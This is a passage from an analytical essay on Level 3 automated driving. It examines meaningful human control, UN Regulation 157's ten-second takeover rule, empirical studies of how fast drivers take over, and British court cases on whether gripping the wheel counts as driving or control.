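If the maker accepts responsibility for whatever happens until the user has had a fair chance to take over, its score in the bottom row rises from 2 to 5, and one party has both the understanding and the responsibility. The handover then deserves its 4 out of 5, even though the commuter's scores are the same and she may not know about the maker's decision.

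A critic could fairly object that the question was whether the person in the driver's seat controls the car, and the theory seems to answer that some engineers do. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept much of this. They call their theory "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and they intend it to apply even where no operator steers anything. People already think this way about lifts. Passengers control only the choice of floor, while the makers and inspectors control the lift itself, and if it falls, people don't expect the passengers to have stopped it.

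Under the theory, a car being "under meaningful human control" does not imply that the human in control is the one behind the wheel, who tends to attract the blame anyway. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, people are suitable bearers of responsibility to the extent that they themselves meet the theory's conditions, and the theory does not settle how much responsibility each of them should then bear. A good score for the car as a whole is therefore not enough to blame the driver. Someone would have to show that the car responded to her reasons and that she understood both the system and her part in it.

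Scoring "the maker" as one person is also a problem. The engineer who understands the lane detection may know nothing about the alert, and the manager who decides how much warning to give may understand neither. Tracing requires a person, so the maker's 5 for understanding assumes that somebody in the company understands the whole system. That could easily be false in a large carmaker with many suppliers.

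### What Tesla users and simulator drivers reported

Researchers at Delft have since studied whether real systems meet the two conditions. Both studies described here concern partial automation, which the driver has to supervise.

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, leaving out four held in German. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and covered safety, trust and everyday use, without mentioning meaningful human control.

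To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features. They checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes, and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both criteria in more than 80% of instances. Emergency braking and collision warnings were inconsistent. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen, while others described their cars braking for nothing. Sometimes a feature worked as described and still bothered the driver, for example by warning of a turning car 200 metres ahead. No driver was positive about a feature that had malfunctioned.

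These are percentages of remarks, so they don't show how often the features fail. The researchers also recruited mainly through Tesla groups on social media, where enthusiasts are probably over-represented.

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were prepared to take corrective action and accepted responsibility. They found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently and differed in confidence. The results also depended on which of the two systems was in use.

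The researchers followed Tesla's guidelines in choosing the driver as the accountable person, and they took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. The study can therefore show whether drivers do what Tesla asks of them, but not whether the driver is the right person to hold accountable.

One driver's remark also suggests that tracking and tracing can conflict. The driver said, "I trust full self-driving to keep me in my lane", and admitted to paying less attention to lane position as a result. The researchers counted this as a success for tracking, because the feature did what both the driver and Tesla wanted. But a supervising driver is supposed to keep paying attention, so the same remark counts against tracing.

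In the other study, published in May, George, Suryana and colleagues tested 24 drivers in a simulator (*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 2026). The drivers were students and researchers from the university, aged 23 to 36. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, each repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car held a steady 50 km/h and the participants could only steer. They drove once without automation and eight times with it. On every automated drive, the system silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the collision. The researchers had warned participants that the system might make such mistakes.

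The automation shared the steering in two ways. Under "haptic shared control", the driver and the system could apply force to the wheel at the same time. Under "traded control", the system stopped steering when the driver applied more than a slight force, and resumed once the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, understood by the car, and responsible, among other things.

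With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less force and kept a larger time-based safety margin from the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often. Some of these differences may be due to measurement, because the researchers had to define a reaction and a takeover differently for the two modes.

The links between what drivers did and what they felt were much weaker. George and colleagues predicted 15 such links and confirmed one: the more the driver and the system steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was following a pre-recorded path, so it had no understanding of the driver. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later felt that they had more control, perhaps because a late swerve is larger and feels more like their own doing.

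The researchers conclude that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met. The same goes for feeling responsible. Participants rated their responsibility highly in both modes, and the researchers suggest that telling them about their role was enough to produce these ratings, even where the system made that role hard to perform. A carmaker could therefore get customers to accept responsibility simply by telling them they have it.

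### Can the theory be tested?

Critics might object that a theory which speaks of "relevant" reasons and "relevant" people can fit almost any case. Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede part of this, saying that society has to decide whose reasons count and that nobody can or should standardise the decision once and for all. They also describe the cascade's scores as subjective. Their mathematical version of the theory covers one scenario, in which an automated car learns to overtake a cyclist, and lacks equations for many of the links between its parts.

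The Delft studies show that researchers can derive predictions from the theory and that those predictions can fail. But George and colleagues attribute most of the failures to their measures or the small sample rather than to the theory. With 24 drivers, they may well be right. Still, if a failed prediction never counts against the theory, the critics have a point. It would also help if people outside Delft ran some of the tests, since the studies share several authors with the 2022 paper.

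In the doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) writes that data from the car can capture some aspects of tracking, such as whether the system and the driver were working against each other at a given moment, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone" because it depends on what a person understood. In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever call a system fully under meaningful human control.

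The theory therefore works better as a set of questions for an investigator than as a test that a car passes or fails. The car's data may show when the alert sounded and when the commuter took the wheel. To judge tracing, the investigator also has to find out what the maker told her, what she believed the system could do, and who decided that the warning was long enough.

There is little direct evidence about Level 3 so far. The Delft project planned a large simulator study of how people respond to a request to take over, but the pandemic reduced it to two studies, each with a lead researcher as the only participant. The drivers in the 2026 experiment were watching the road and expected the system to make mistakes. Suryana offers another proposition for debate, that operators will keep feeling responsible only while they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that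 is true, it is a problem for Level 3, which encourages the commuter to stop thinking about the road.

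## How a takeover works and how well people manage it

In much of the world, regulation sets a minimum time that a Level 3 system must wait for its user. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods. If the user ignores a request to intervene, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. Whether the commuter can really serve as the fallback depends largely on what she can do in that time.

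The regulation covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and lets capable systems change lanes. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties, including the European Union, Britain and Japan. China and the United States are not among them, so the Chinese pilot cars and the American version of Drive Pilot fall under other rules.

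Four supplements have followed since 2023. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), they cover data recording, cross-references, electromagnetic interference, engine restarts and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions the handover times.

A UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) has since sent the draft to governments, and it counts as adopted unless they object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, so some future Level 3 cars may follow a different handover procedure.

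### From the alert to the stop

Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as the exit at the end of a motorway trip, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry. Before a planned event, the system must alert the user early enough that it can still stop the car in time if she doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as the commuter's crash scene with police directing traffic, it must alert her as soon as it detects the problem. It must also alert her immediately if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

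The alert, which the regulation calls a transition demand, then follows a fixed sequence.

| Time since the alert began | What the system does |
|---|---|
| **0 seconds** | Shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Shuts off films, games and the like on the car's own displays. Keeps driving. |
| **4 seconds at the latest** | Makes the warning more insistent. It must now include something the user can feel, unless the car is standing still. |
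| **10 seconds at the earliest** | Begins the stopping manoeuvre, switches on the hazard lights and changes the signal again to show the urgency. |
| **Until the car has stopped** | Aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The user can still take over. |

Shutting off the car's displays helps if the user is watching a film on one of them, but not if they are using a phone or reading a book.

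The system may slow the car while it waits for the driver to take over, but it should not normally stop unless something is in the way. When it begins the stopping manoeuvre, it has to choose the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes, and otherwise it is the current lane. The car then stays there until somebody drives it away, and the system will not switch on again until the next engine start.

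*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a Virginia Tech review (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), compared the three Level 3 systems then on sale. Drive Pilot gave the user a stated limit of ten seconds to take over, during which it tightened her seat belt, lit the steering wheel red and sounded a chime. If she did not respond, it stopped in its lane and called the emergency services. BMW's system also stopped in its lane. Honda's, which went on sale in Japan in 2021, could move to the outermost lane, or to the shoulder if there was one. Honda had not published a time limit for taking over.

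The system must normally wait at least ten seconds after requesting a takeover before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, but it may begin immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure may also leave it unable to do everything the regulation normally requires, although it must still aim for a safe handover. A driver with a burst tyre may therefore have much less than ten seconds of help from the system.

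The system goes on driving during the ten seconds after the alert starts, but the car may reach an unplanned hazard sooner, because its sensors may not detect the hazard that far ahead. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires them to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 46 metres, which it covers in less than three seconds. If there is a wreck in the lane, the system has to brake for it, at full force if necessary, while the alert is still sounding.

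The distances are longer for a planned event. A car that continues at 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 520 metres to stop. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres.

### How the car checks that somebody is there

Before switching on, the system must confirm that the user is in the driver's seat, has her belt fastened, and is available to take over. It keeps checking throughout the trip and requests a takeover if she unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

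The system must detect at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds to count the driver as available. The regulation's examples include blinking, a conscious movement of the head or body, and an input to a control that only the driver uses. If the system detects fewer than two signs, it must warn the driver at once, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a request to intervene.

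Suppose the commuter falls asleep just after the system has registered two signs that she is available, and the request to intervene comes as late as the regulation allows. The first warning comes after 30 seconds and the request 15 seconds later. The stopping manoeuvre can't begin until 10 seconds after that, 55 seconds after she fell asleep. At 95 km/h, the car covers about 1.5 kilometres in that time with nobody able to take over. A good camera could shorten this considerably, because the system is allowed to treat her as unavailable at any moment. Hua and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Shi and Frey that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving, so this case is plausible.

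A user absorbed in a novel easily passes the availability check because she blinks and turns pages. The check can establish that she is awake and in her seat, but it does not measure how long she would need to shift her attention from the book to driving.

The system makes another check when she takes hold of the wheel in response to an alert. It switches off only if it also finds her attentive, which requires at least one of three signs: she is looking mainly at the road ahead, she is looking at the mirrors, or her head movements are directed mainly towards driving. This is stricter than checking for hands alone, but the test-track drivers who crashed into an object they were looking at would have passed it too. (The regulation has further rules for a user who overrides the system by steering or braking.)

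### What the commuter has to do

A takeover involves a series of mental and physical steps, which for the commuter come down to seven.

The driver has to notice the alert and then stop what she is doing. She can put down a paperback quickly, but a cup of coffee takes more care. Then she has to look ahead and in the mirrors, because getting around a wreck may mean moving into a lane she knows nothing about.

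A driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. Researchers use "situation awareness" to mean an up-to-date understanding of what is happening around the car. The commuter has to see that the blue lights belong to a stationary police car, that the officer is waving traffic to the left and that the van beside her is not going to let her in. She also has to work out what her own car is doing in response. People need roughly six to ten seconds to build up adequate awareness and prepare to act, according to the evidence Hua and colleagues reviewed.

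She then decides whether to brake, wait or change lanes, and carries out her decision with her hands and feet. Finally, she has to stabilise the car by holding a steady position and speed while she deals with whatever comes next.

People do not always take these steps in order. A startled user can grab the wheel before looking at anything. A short takeover time may therefore mean either that she understood the scene quickly or that she acted before she understood it.

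### How long people take to respond

Many early experiments put drivers in urgent situations and gave them only a few seconds to respond. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested how long people take when they don't have to hurry. They asked 26 men and women aged 20 to 52 to take control back from the automation in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres in the longest.

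Eriksson and Stanton report that the distracting task made people slower and their times more varied. They concluded that designers should allow for the whole range. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends the same, because a system timed for the average person gives many people too little time to take over.

The slowest time comes from a small group, so it is weak evidence of how many drivers in a thousand would take that long. The participants also had no reason to rush. A person who takes 25 seconds when nothing is at stake might take eight if the car were shaking her seat.

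*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. It used three complementary methods, one of which compared conditions within the same study so that differences between laboratories could not distort the result.

With all three methods, more urgent situations were associated with shorter takeover times. People also took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment, and if the alert used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at. Zhang and colleagues did not find a consistent effect of age, which suggests that older users are not the only ones who will struggle.

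These results are consistent with Regulation 157's requirement for a sound or vibration from the start of a takeover request and something the user can feel by the fourth second. However, the commuter is holding a book and reading it, both of which are associated with slower responses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean takeover time rose and fell with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times vary. So if reading adds a second or two to the average, it probably adds more to the slowest responses. Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual times could have been much longer than the study means, and that collisions come from the outliers.

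Even rare late responses can matter on a busy road network. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers take more than ten seconds to answer one takeover request in a hundred. A commuter who receives two requests on each of 220 working days would miss the limit four or five times a year. Ten thousand such commuters would trigger about 44,000 stopping manoeuvres a year, some of them in live motorway lanes.

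### How long people take to drive normally again

Takeover time is a poor measure of how well someone drives after taking over, and the meta-analysis did not cover driving quality. The evidence on quality is less clear, partly because people can drive badly in many ways.

Hua and colleagues report that drivers in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues typically took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation disengaged, and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control of the car. The gap between the two figures is important because a driver can have her hands back on the wheel well before she is driving normally. Part of the delay arose because drivers could not predict when the automation would disengage, so their attention was often elsewhere when it did. Drivers should do better with a system that keeps driving while it sounds a loud, escalating alert.

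A more recent study, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, suggests that the effects can last much longer. Hua and colleagues report that it found driving can be less stable for up to five minutes after someone switches back to it from another activity. At 95 km/h, the car covers almost eight kilometres in that time, which may well be further than the commuter has left to drive. Less stable driving is not necessarily dangerous, though, because a driver may wander a little within her lane without ever coming near another car.

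A 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, which the review also covers, found that drivers with less time available took over faster but less effectively. A carmaker could therefore shorten its average takeover time by rushing drivers, but they would drive worse.

The type of activity also matters. A review by Hua and colleagues cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which people who had been listening to novels understood the traffic much better during a takeover than people who had been watching TikTok or playing games. Playing games imposed the highest mental load of the three. But the review also cites a 2023 study by McKerral and colleagues, which found that continuing with another activity may help people build and maintain situation awareness over time. Some activities may at least keep the user awake, while watching the road for a long time may not.

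### Ten seconds of road

In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at a constant 60 km/h, the regulation's original limit; 264 metres at 95 km/h, the later German limit for Drive Pilot; and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows.

The table below places the commuter's takeover along these distances. The times do not all come from one experiment. They illustrate a fairly good response from someone who has been reading, except in the last row, which uses the 40 seconds from the 2014 simulator study, counted here from the alert.

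| By this point she has… | Time | At 60 km/h | At 95 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticed the alert** | 1 s | 17 m | 26 m | 36 m |
| **Put the book down** | 2.5 s | 42 m | 66 m | 90 m |
| **Looked at the road and mirrors** | 3.5 s | 58 m | 92 m | 126 m |
| **Understood the scene** | 7 s | 117 m | 185 m | 253 m |
| **Decided what to do** | 8 s | 133 m | 211 m | 289 m |
| **Begun to steer or brake** | 9 s | 150 m | 238 m | 325 m |
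| *Stopping manoeuvre may begin* | 10 s | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| **Returned to steady driving** | up to 40 s | 667 m | 1,056 m | 1,444 m |

On these figures, she beats the limit by a second at every speed, but she may not be able to do much in that second.

Suppose the wreck is exactly ten seconds away and the system, contrary to the regulation, does nothing about it. If she brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 50 from 95 km/h and 93 from 130 km/h. She must start braking within 8.8 seconds at 60 km/h, 8.1 at 95 km/h and 7.4 at 130 km/h. She acts at nine seconds, so she hits the wreck in all three cases, though not very fast at 60 km/h.

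This is why it matters that the system keeps driving. If it slows the car as soon as it detects the wreck, the car covers less distance during each later stage, and the commuter may finish taking over at walking pace before reaching the wreck. If it doesn't slow the car, ten seconds leaves her only about seven and a half to notice, look, understand and decide at motorway speed.

### What simulators cannot show

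Nearly all the numbers so far come from simulators, where people cannot get hurt. Participants have less reason to hurry, so they could be slower than drivers on real roads. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates people's ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

Other features of an experiment probably make people look better at taking over than they are. Volunteers in a study of automated driving expect something to happen before the session ends. They may also face several takeovers in an afternoon, and people respond faster with practice during an experiment. A commuter might have slept badly the night before and be thoroughly bored after three weeks of reading undisturbed while the system drove competently, and a simulator session can't reproduce those three weeks.

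The alerts tested in experiments may also differ from those in production cars, according to Hua and colleagues. They are unsure whether the alerts and coloured lights in current Level 3 cars effectively regain a driver's attention.

There is little evidence so far from real roads about how well drivers take over. According to Hua and colleagues, public crash reports to the American road safety agency listed no crash involving a Level 3 system such as Drive Pilot up to 13 June 2025. But Drive Pilot was the only such system on sale there, and its tight limits restricted how much anyone could use it. With so little driving, there could easily be no reported crashes even if some takeovers went badly.

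### Is ten seconds enough for an ordinary user?

There is a reasonable case that ten seconds is enough. Hua and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dillmann and colleagues in which drivers took about 5.6 seconds on average to take over in non-urgent situations. In 2024, Alms and Wagner judged seven seconds adequate even for someone occupied with another activity. Heinrich and colleagues found in 2025 that drivers with ten seconds could respond safely to simple road blockages. On this evidence, a regulator who chose ten seconds would give the typical driver several seconds to spare.

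Defenders of the rule can add that if the driver does nothing, a car approved under Regulation 157 brakes for obstacles and eventually stops itself, whereas experiments often end in a simulated collision. A user who needs 14 seconds can still take over, though the car will probably be slowing down with its hazard lights on by then. The alertness checks should also detect many users who could never respond in time. On this view, the limit only has to be long enough to make stopping manoeuvres rare.

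However, the commuter differs from the average participant, and a crash scene is more complex than a simple blockage. Hua and colleagues report that Kuehn and colleagues, in 2017, thought ten seconds might be too short for a safe takeover by people who had been reading or doing tasks on a tablet, which is close to what she was doing. In their review, Hua and colleagues themselves estimate that demanding situations may require 12 to 15 seconds or more. Relying on averages is also open to the objection Eriksson and Stanton raised in 2017, that research had drifted away from designing for everyone and towards designing for the mean or median driver.

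A rule that relies on the stopping manoeuvre when users take over too slowly also shifts some of the risk to the drivers behind, who did not agree to it and may come upon a stationary car in a live lane.

The two sides mostly disagree about what a user should be able to do in ten seconds. Most awake users can probably put something down, look up and take the wheel in that time if the situation is simple, especially at traffic-jam speeds. The evidence does not support the broader claim that an ordinary user can go from reading to driving competently in ten seconds, in any situation that prompts an alert. The studies of driving quality are evidence against that claim, and so is the range of times in the Southampton experiment, even allowing for its small sample.

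Hua and colleagues say that there is no universally accepted takeover time and that, ideally, systems would adjust it to the user's state and the complexity of the road. They still recommend at least ten seconds, with a warning before the takeover request. General Motors, which is developing its own eyes-off system, helped fund their work, but these recommendations would not make a carmaker's job easier.

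An earlier warning seems the most useful of these ideas when the system knows what is coming. If it warns the commuter two minutes before her exit, she can finish her page and watch the traffic for a while before she has to drive. The system may not be able to warn her about the police officer or the wreck until its sensors detect them.

If a user is slow to take over, the car can still carry out the stopping manoeuvre. But a user who takes the wheel after three seconds and looks straight ahead can pass the attentiveness check, even though, by the table's timings, she would need another four seconds to understand the scene. The system then switches off and leaves her to drive, with only separate aids such as emergency braking to help.

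## Why taking hold of the wheel is not the same as control

Taking hold of the wheel is not the same as having control of the car, in the sense that would make it fair to hold the driver responsible for where it goes. After a crash, a cabin video may show the commuter's hands on the wheel for the last two or three seconds, and an investigator could easily conclude that she had control from the moment she touched it. The argument against that conclusion has five premises.

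1. To control a moving car, a person has to know what is happening around it.
2. She needs a workable option, something she could do that would avoid the harm.
3. She needs enough time to do it.
4. She needs authority over the car, so that it obeys her hands and feet.
5. Taking hold of the wheel gives her authority at most.

Taking hold of the wheel therefore does not by itself give the commuter control, though a person holding the wheel may still have it. If the commuter has put her book down and watched the traffic for a minute, she may already have everything control requires except authority, and then taking the wheel does put her in control.

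### Does control require awareness?

A blindfolded driver can still make a car go left by turning the wheel. If "control" means regulating the car's motion, as it does for engineers, she has control, so the premise that control requires awareness is false. The premise that responsibility requires awareness is much more plausible, because she can't steer away from a cyclist she doesn't know about.

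The premise needs a qualification, because ignorance doesn't excuse a driver who is at fault for not knowing. A driver who shuts her eyes for a dare and hits a cyclist didn't know the cyclist was there either, but nobody would excuse her. People blame her for shutting her eyes, which she did while she could see the road. The commuter also stopped watching the road when she started reading, but the car's design allowed her to.

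The driver also needs to know what the automation is doing. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, call this mode awareness. Without it, she may hold the wheel gently because she believes the system is still steering when it has stopped.

Automation can reduce a driver's awareness, but De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which awareness improved, probably because motivated drivers used the attention they saved to watch the traffic. So a Level 3 user may know exactly what is around her when she takes the wheel, but only if she has been watching.

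### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the obstacle

In the test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed the video of those 76 drivers to establish when each one reacted, touched the wheel, steered or braked.

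The drivers sat in a Volvo on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and that they could steer or brake at any time. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The other 46 could take their hands off.

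After half an hour, the test car came over a crest and the obstacle, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, appeared 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds and 60 metres to react. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). The groups were not perfectly matched, because 16 of the 46 came from an earlier experiment with less thorough instructions. But Pipkorn and colleagues also compared only the 60 drivers from the later experiment, half of whom had to hold the wheel. The median driver in that half began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other half. The difference was not significant.

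Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about half started to steer, but too late, and a third never touched the wheel. None braked. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

Drivers' trust in the automation distinguished those who crashed from those who didn't far better than whether they were holding the wheel. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link only as an association.

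All of this concerned supervised automation, without the alert that a Level 3 system is supposed to give. Pipkorn and colleagues predicted that an alert would make drivers respond earlier, and later experiments supported this, since nobody crashed when a request to take over came before the same event. The study is therefore poor evidence that Level 3 users will crash, but it supports the fifth premise well, because nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel still crashed into an obstacle in plain view.

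Holding the wheel may help more in other emergencies. If the automation suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver with her hands on the wheel may counter-steer by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who ignored visual reminders were then required to hold the wheel. These drivers were more successful at correcting the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel can also keep them from holding a phone.

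### What a steering-wheel sensor measures

Many cars check for hands on the steering wheel by measuring torque, the twisting force on the wheel. This is only a rough test, because a hand resting on the wheel may hardly twist it. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a driver whose car failed to detect the driver's hand on the wheel and switched the automation off. A driver whose mind is elsewhere, however, can pass the check with an occasional tug.

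A sensor that detected skin contact would register the resting hand, but it would also accept a driver who was not paying attention. Neither sensor can detect whether the driver has noticed the lorry ahead.

Pipkorn and colleagues describe hands on the wheel as the first sign that a driver is physically controlling the car, but add that nobody yet knows how much force or how many steering corrections control also takes. In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) discuss three crashes in 2016 and 2018, two involving Teslas and one an Uber test car. They argue that even if the people in the driver's seats had been touching the wheel, they would not have been exerting any significant force on it, so the automation would still have been in operational control.

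A driver can learn more from the wheel if she and the automation steer together all the time, because she feels through her hands how the system is steering. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is better than having the two take turns, but they agree that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones. Level 3 systems can't rely on shared steering because they let the user take her hands off the wheel, for example to hold a book.

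### A workable option, and time to use it

Suppose the commuter's car is travelling at 130 km/h towards a wreck blocking its lane 85 metres ahead, and the system has failed to respond. She looks up and takes hold of the wheel. Even if she immediately braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she would need 93 metres to stop, so she would hit the wreck at about 38 km/h.

She could still avoid the wreck by changing lanes, if the next lane is empty. Moving over 3.5 metres, the width of one lane, takes just under 2.2 seconds if the car accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared and then decelerates at the same rate. The car travels about 78 metres in that time, which leaves her about a fifth of a second to begin steering. This calculation ignores the car's delay in responding.

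She doesn't know whether it is empty, and a fifth of a second is not long enough to find out. With the same wheel, the same car and the same distance to the wreck, a driver who had been watching the traffic might already have known, and would then have had an option she could use.

This also shows that the premises are not independent. Awareness takes time to acquire, and without it a person can't tell which of her options would work. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that drivers supervising automation also need time to regain awareness, which a sudden failure may not leave them. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people in a simulator made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when the automation was on than when they drove manually.

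People with very little time do sometimes avoid crashes, but avoiding a crash doesn't by itself show that they had control. A driver who swerves blindly into an empty lane is lucky, because she would have made the same movement if a motorcyclist had been there. By the same reasoning, if she swerves blindly and crashes, the crash doesn't show that she had control and misused it.

The Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how someone can have authority without any of the rest. According to Calvert and colleagues, the system detected a pedestrian six seconds before the collision and, 1.3 seconds before it, determined that the car had to brake. Its emergency braking was disabled, and Uber had not designed it to alert the operator. The operator was free to brake earlier but was distracted, and reacted less than a second before the car hit the pedestrian, who died.

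Uber was relying on the operator to watch the road. Someone who had been watching might have had several seconds to act, so the operator lost that time at least partly because of distraction. A Level 3 user who was reading could lose the same seconds without breaking any instruction.

### Does the wheel even give her authority?

Whether taking the wheel gives the driver authority over the car depends on how the designers programmed the system to respond to the driver's hands on the wheel.

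SAE International expects a Level 3 system to yield when the user requests it, because the user may have felt a fault the system doesn't monitor. The system yields whether or not the user is ready to drive, so its yielding is not evidence that they were ready.

Designers can be more cautious about handing over control at Level 4, where the system doesn't need a human to take over. In one of SAE International's examples, the system may release the steering gradually in a tight bend, as the user's steering shows that she is fully engaged again. In the other, the car is travelling fast in a convoy with very small gaps between vehicles. The system may delay the handover until it has taken the car out of the convoy, since a human may be unable to drive safely that close to other vehicles.

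In both examples, the system treats the user's attempt to take over as a request and can delay handing over control until it is safer to do so. A Level 3 system hands over control more readily because it is less able to drive without the user, even though she may be no better prepared than a Level 4 user when both have been reading.

UN Regulation 157 takes some account of this problem. Taking hold of the wheel after an alert isn't enough to switch the system off, because the regulation also requires the attentiveness check described earlier.

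A driver's authority can also be brief. In the Delft simulator described earlier, the version of the automation that took turns with the driver resumed steering about a second after she eased off. A driver who thought she had switched it off for good would have been wrong. An investigator of such a car needs to know whether the driver or the automation was steering at each moment, which a photograph of her hands can't show.

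### Passengers who seized the wheel

British judges have had to decide whether a passenger who grabs the steering wheel is driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper by the two bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain, collects the main cases. In England and Wales, a person can't be driving unless she is "in a substantial sense controlling the movement and direction of the car". The judges also ask whether her actions count as driving in the ordinary meaning of the word.

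In *Jones v Pratt*, a front-seat passenger grabbed the wheel for a moment and the car left the road. The passenger was drunk, according to LCCSA's *Jones v Pratt* (1982), a note published by an association of London criminal lawyers. The court held that he was not driving. In *Tyler v Whatmore*, reported in 1976, the passenger had both hands on the wheel while somebody else sat in the driver's seat. The court held that both were driving.

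The first passenger was not driving, even though he touched the wheel and the car changed direction as a result. This suggests that having a hand on the wheel is not the same as control. The difference between the two passengers seems to be how far each had taken over the steering. The two commissions describe the English approach as pragmatic, a matter of "fact and degree".

Unlike either passenger, the commuter has the job of taking over, so she is more like someone supervising a learner driver. A 2004 High Court judgment, available from the National Archives, quotes a textbook author's opinion that a supervisor who momentarily takes over the steering may well be "driving", which the author connects with the supervisor's duties. This opinion carries less weight than a ruling. If it is right, a two-second grab of the wheel that would not make an ordinary passenger the driver might make the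 commuter one.

Even then, finding that she was driving would not prove that she had the kind of control that matters for blame. The Court of Appeal case *R v OFM* (2026) is an unusually clear example. A man leaned into a car from outside and turned the ignition key to warm it up. The car had been left in gear, and it shot forward and struck a pushchair. A six-month-old girl died. The trial judge ruled that there was too little evidence that the man had been driving. In May the appeal judges disagreed and sent the question back for a jury to decide.

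They reasoned that someone can be driving a car without having "effective control" of it. If the law required such control, anyone who lost it through carelessness would no longer count as driving from that moment on. The Court of Appeal also stressed that the man had chosen to start the engine from a position where he couldn't reach the brake. A Level 3 user who is still working out what is happening doesn't yet have the knowledge she needs to control the car, but the manufacturer had told her that she could stop watching.

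Other cases separate driving from control. In *Burgoyne v Phillips*, a drunk man sat behind the wheel, failed to notice that the keys were missing and the steering was locked, and let the car roll 30 feet. The court held that he was driving, although he couldn't have steered. An English court held that a man pushing his car with one hand on the wheel was not driving it, but five Scottish judges later held that a man doing much the same thing was driving.

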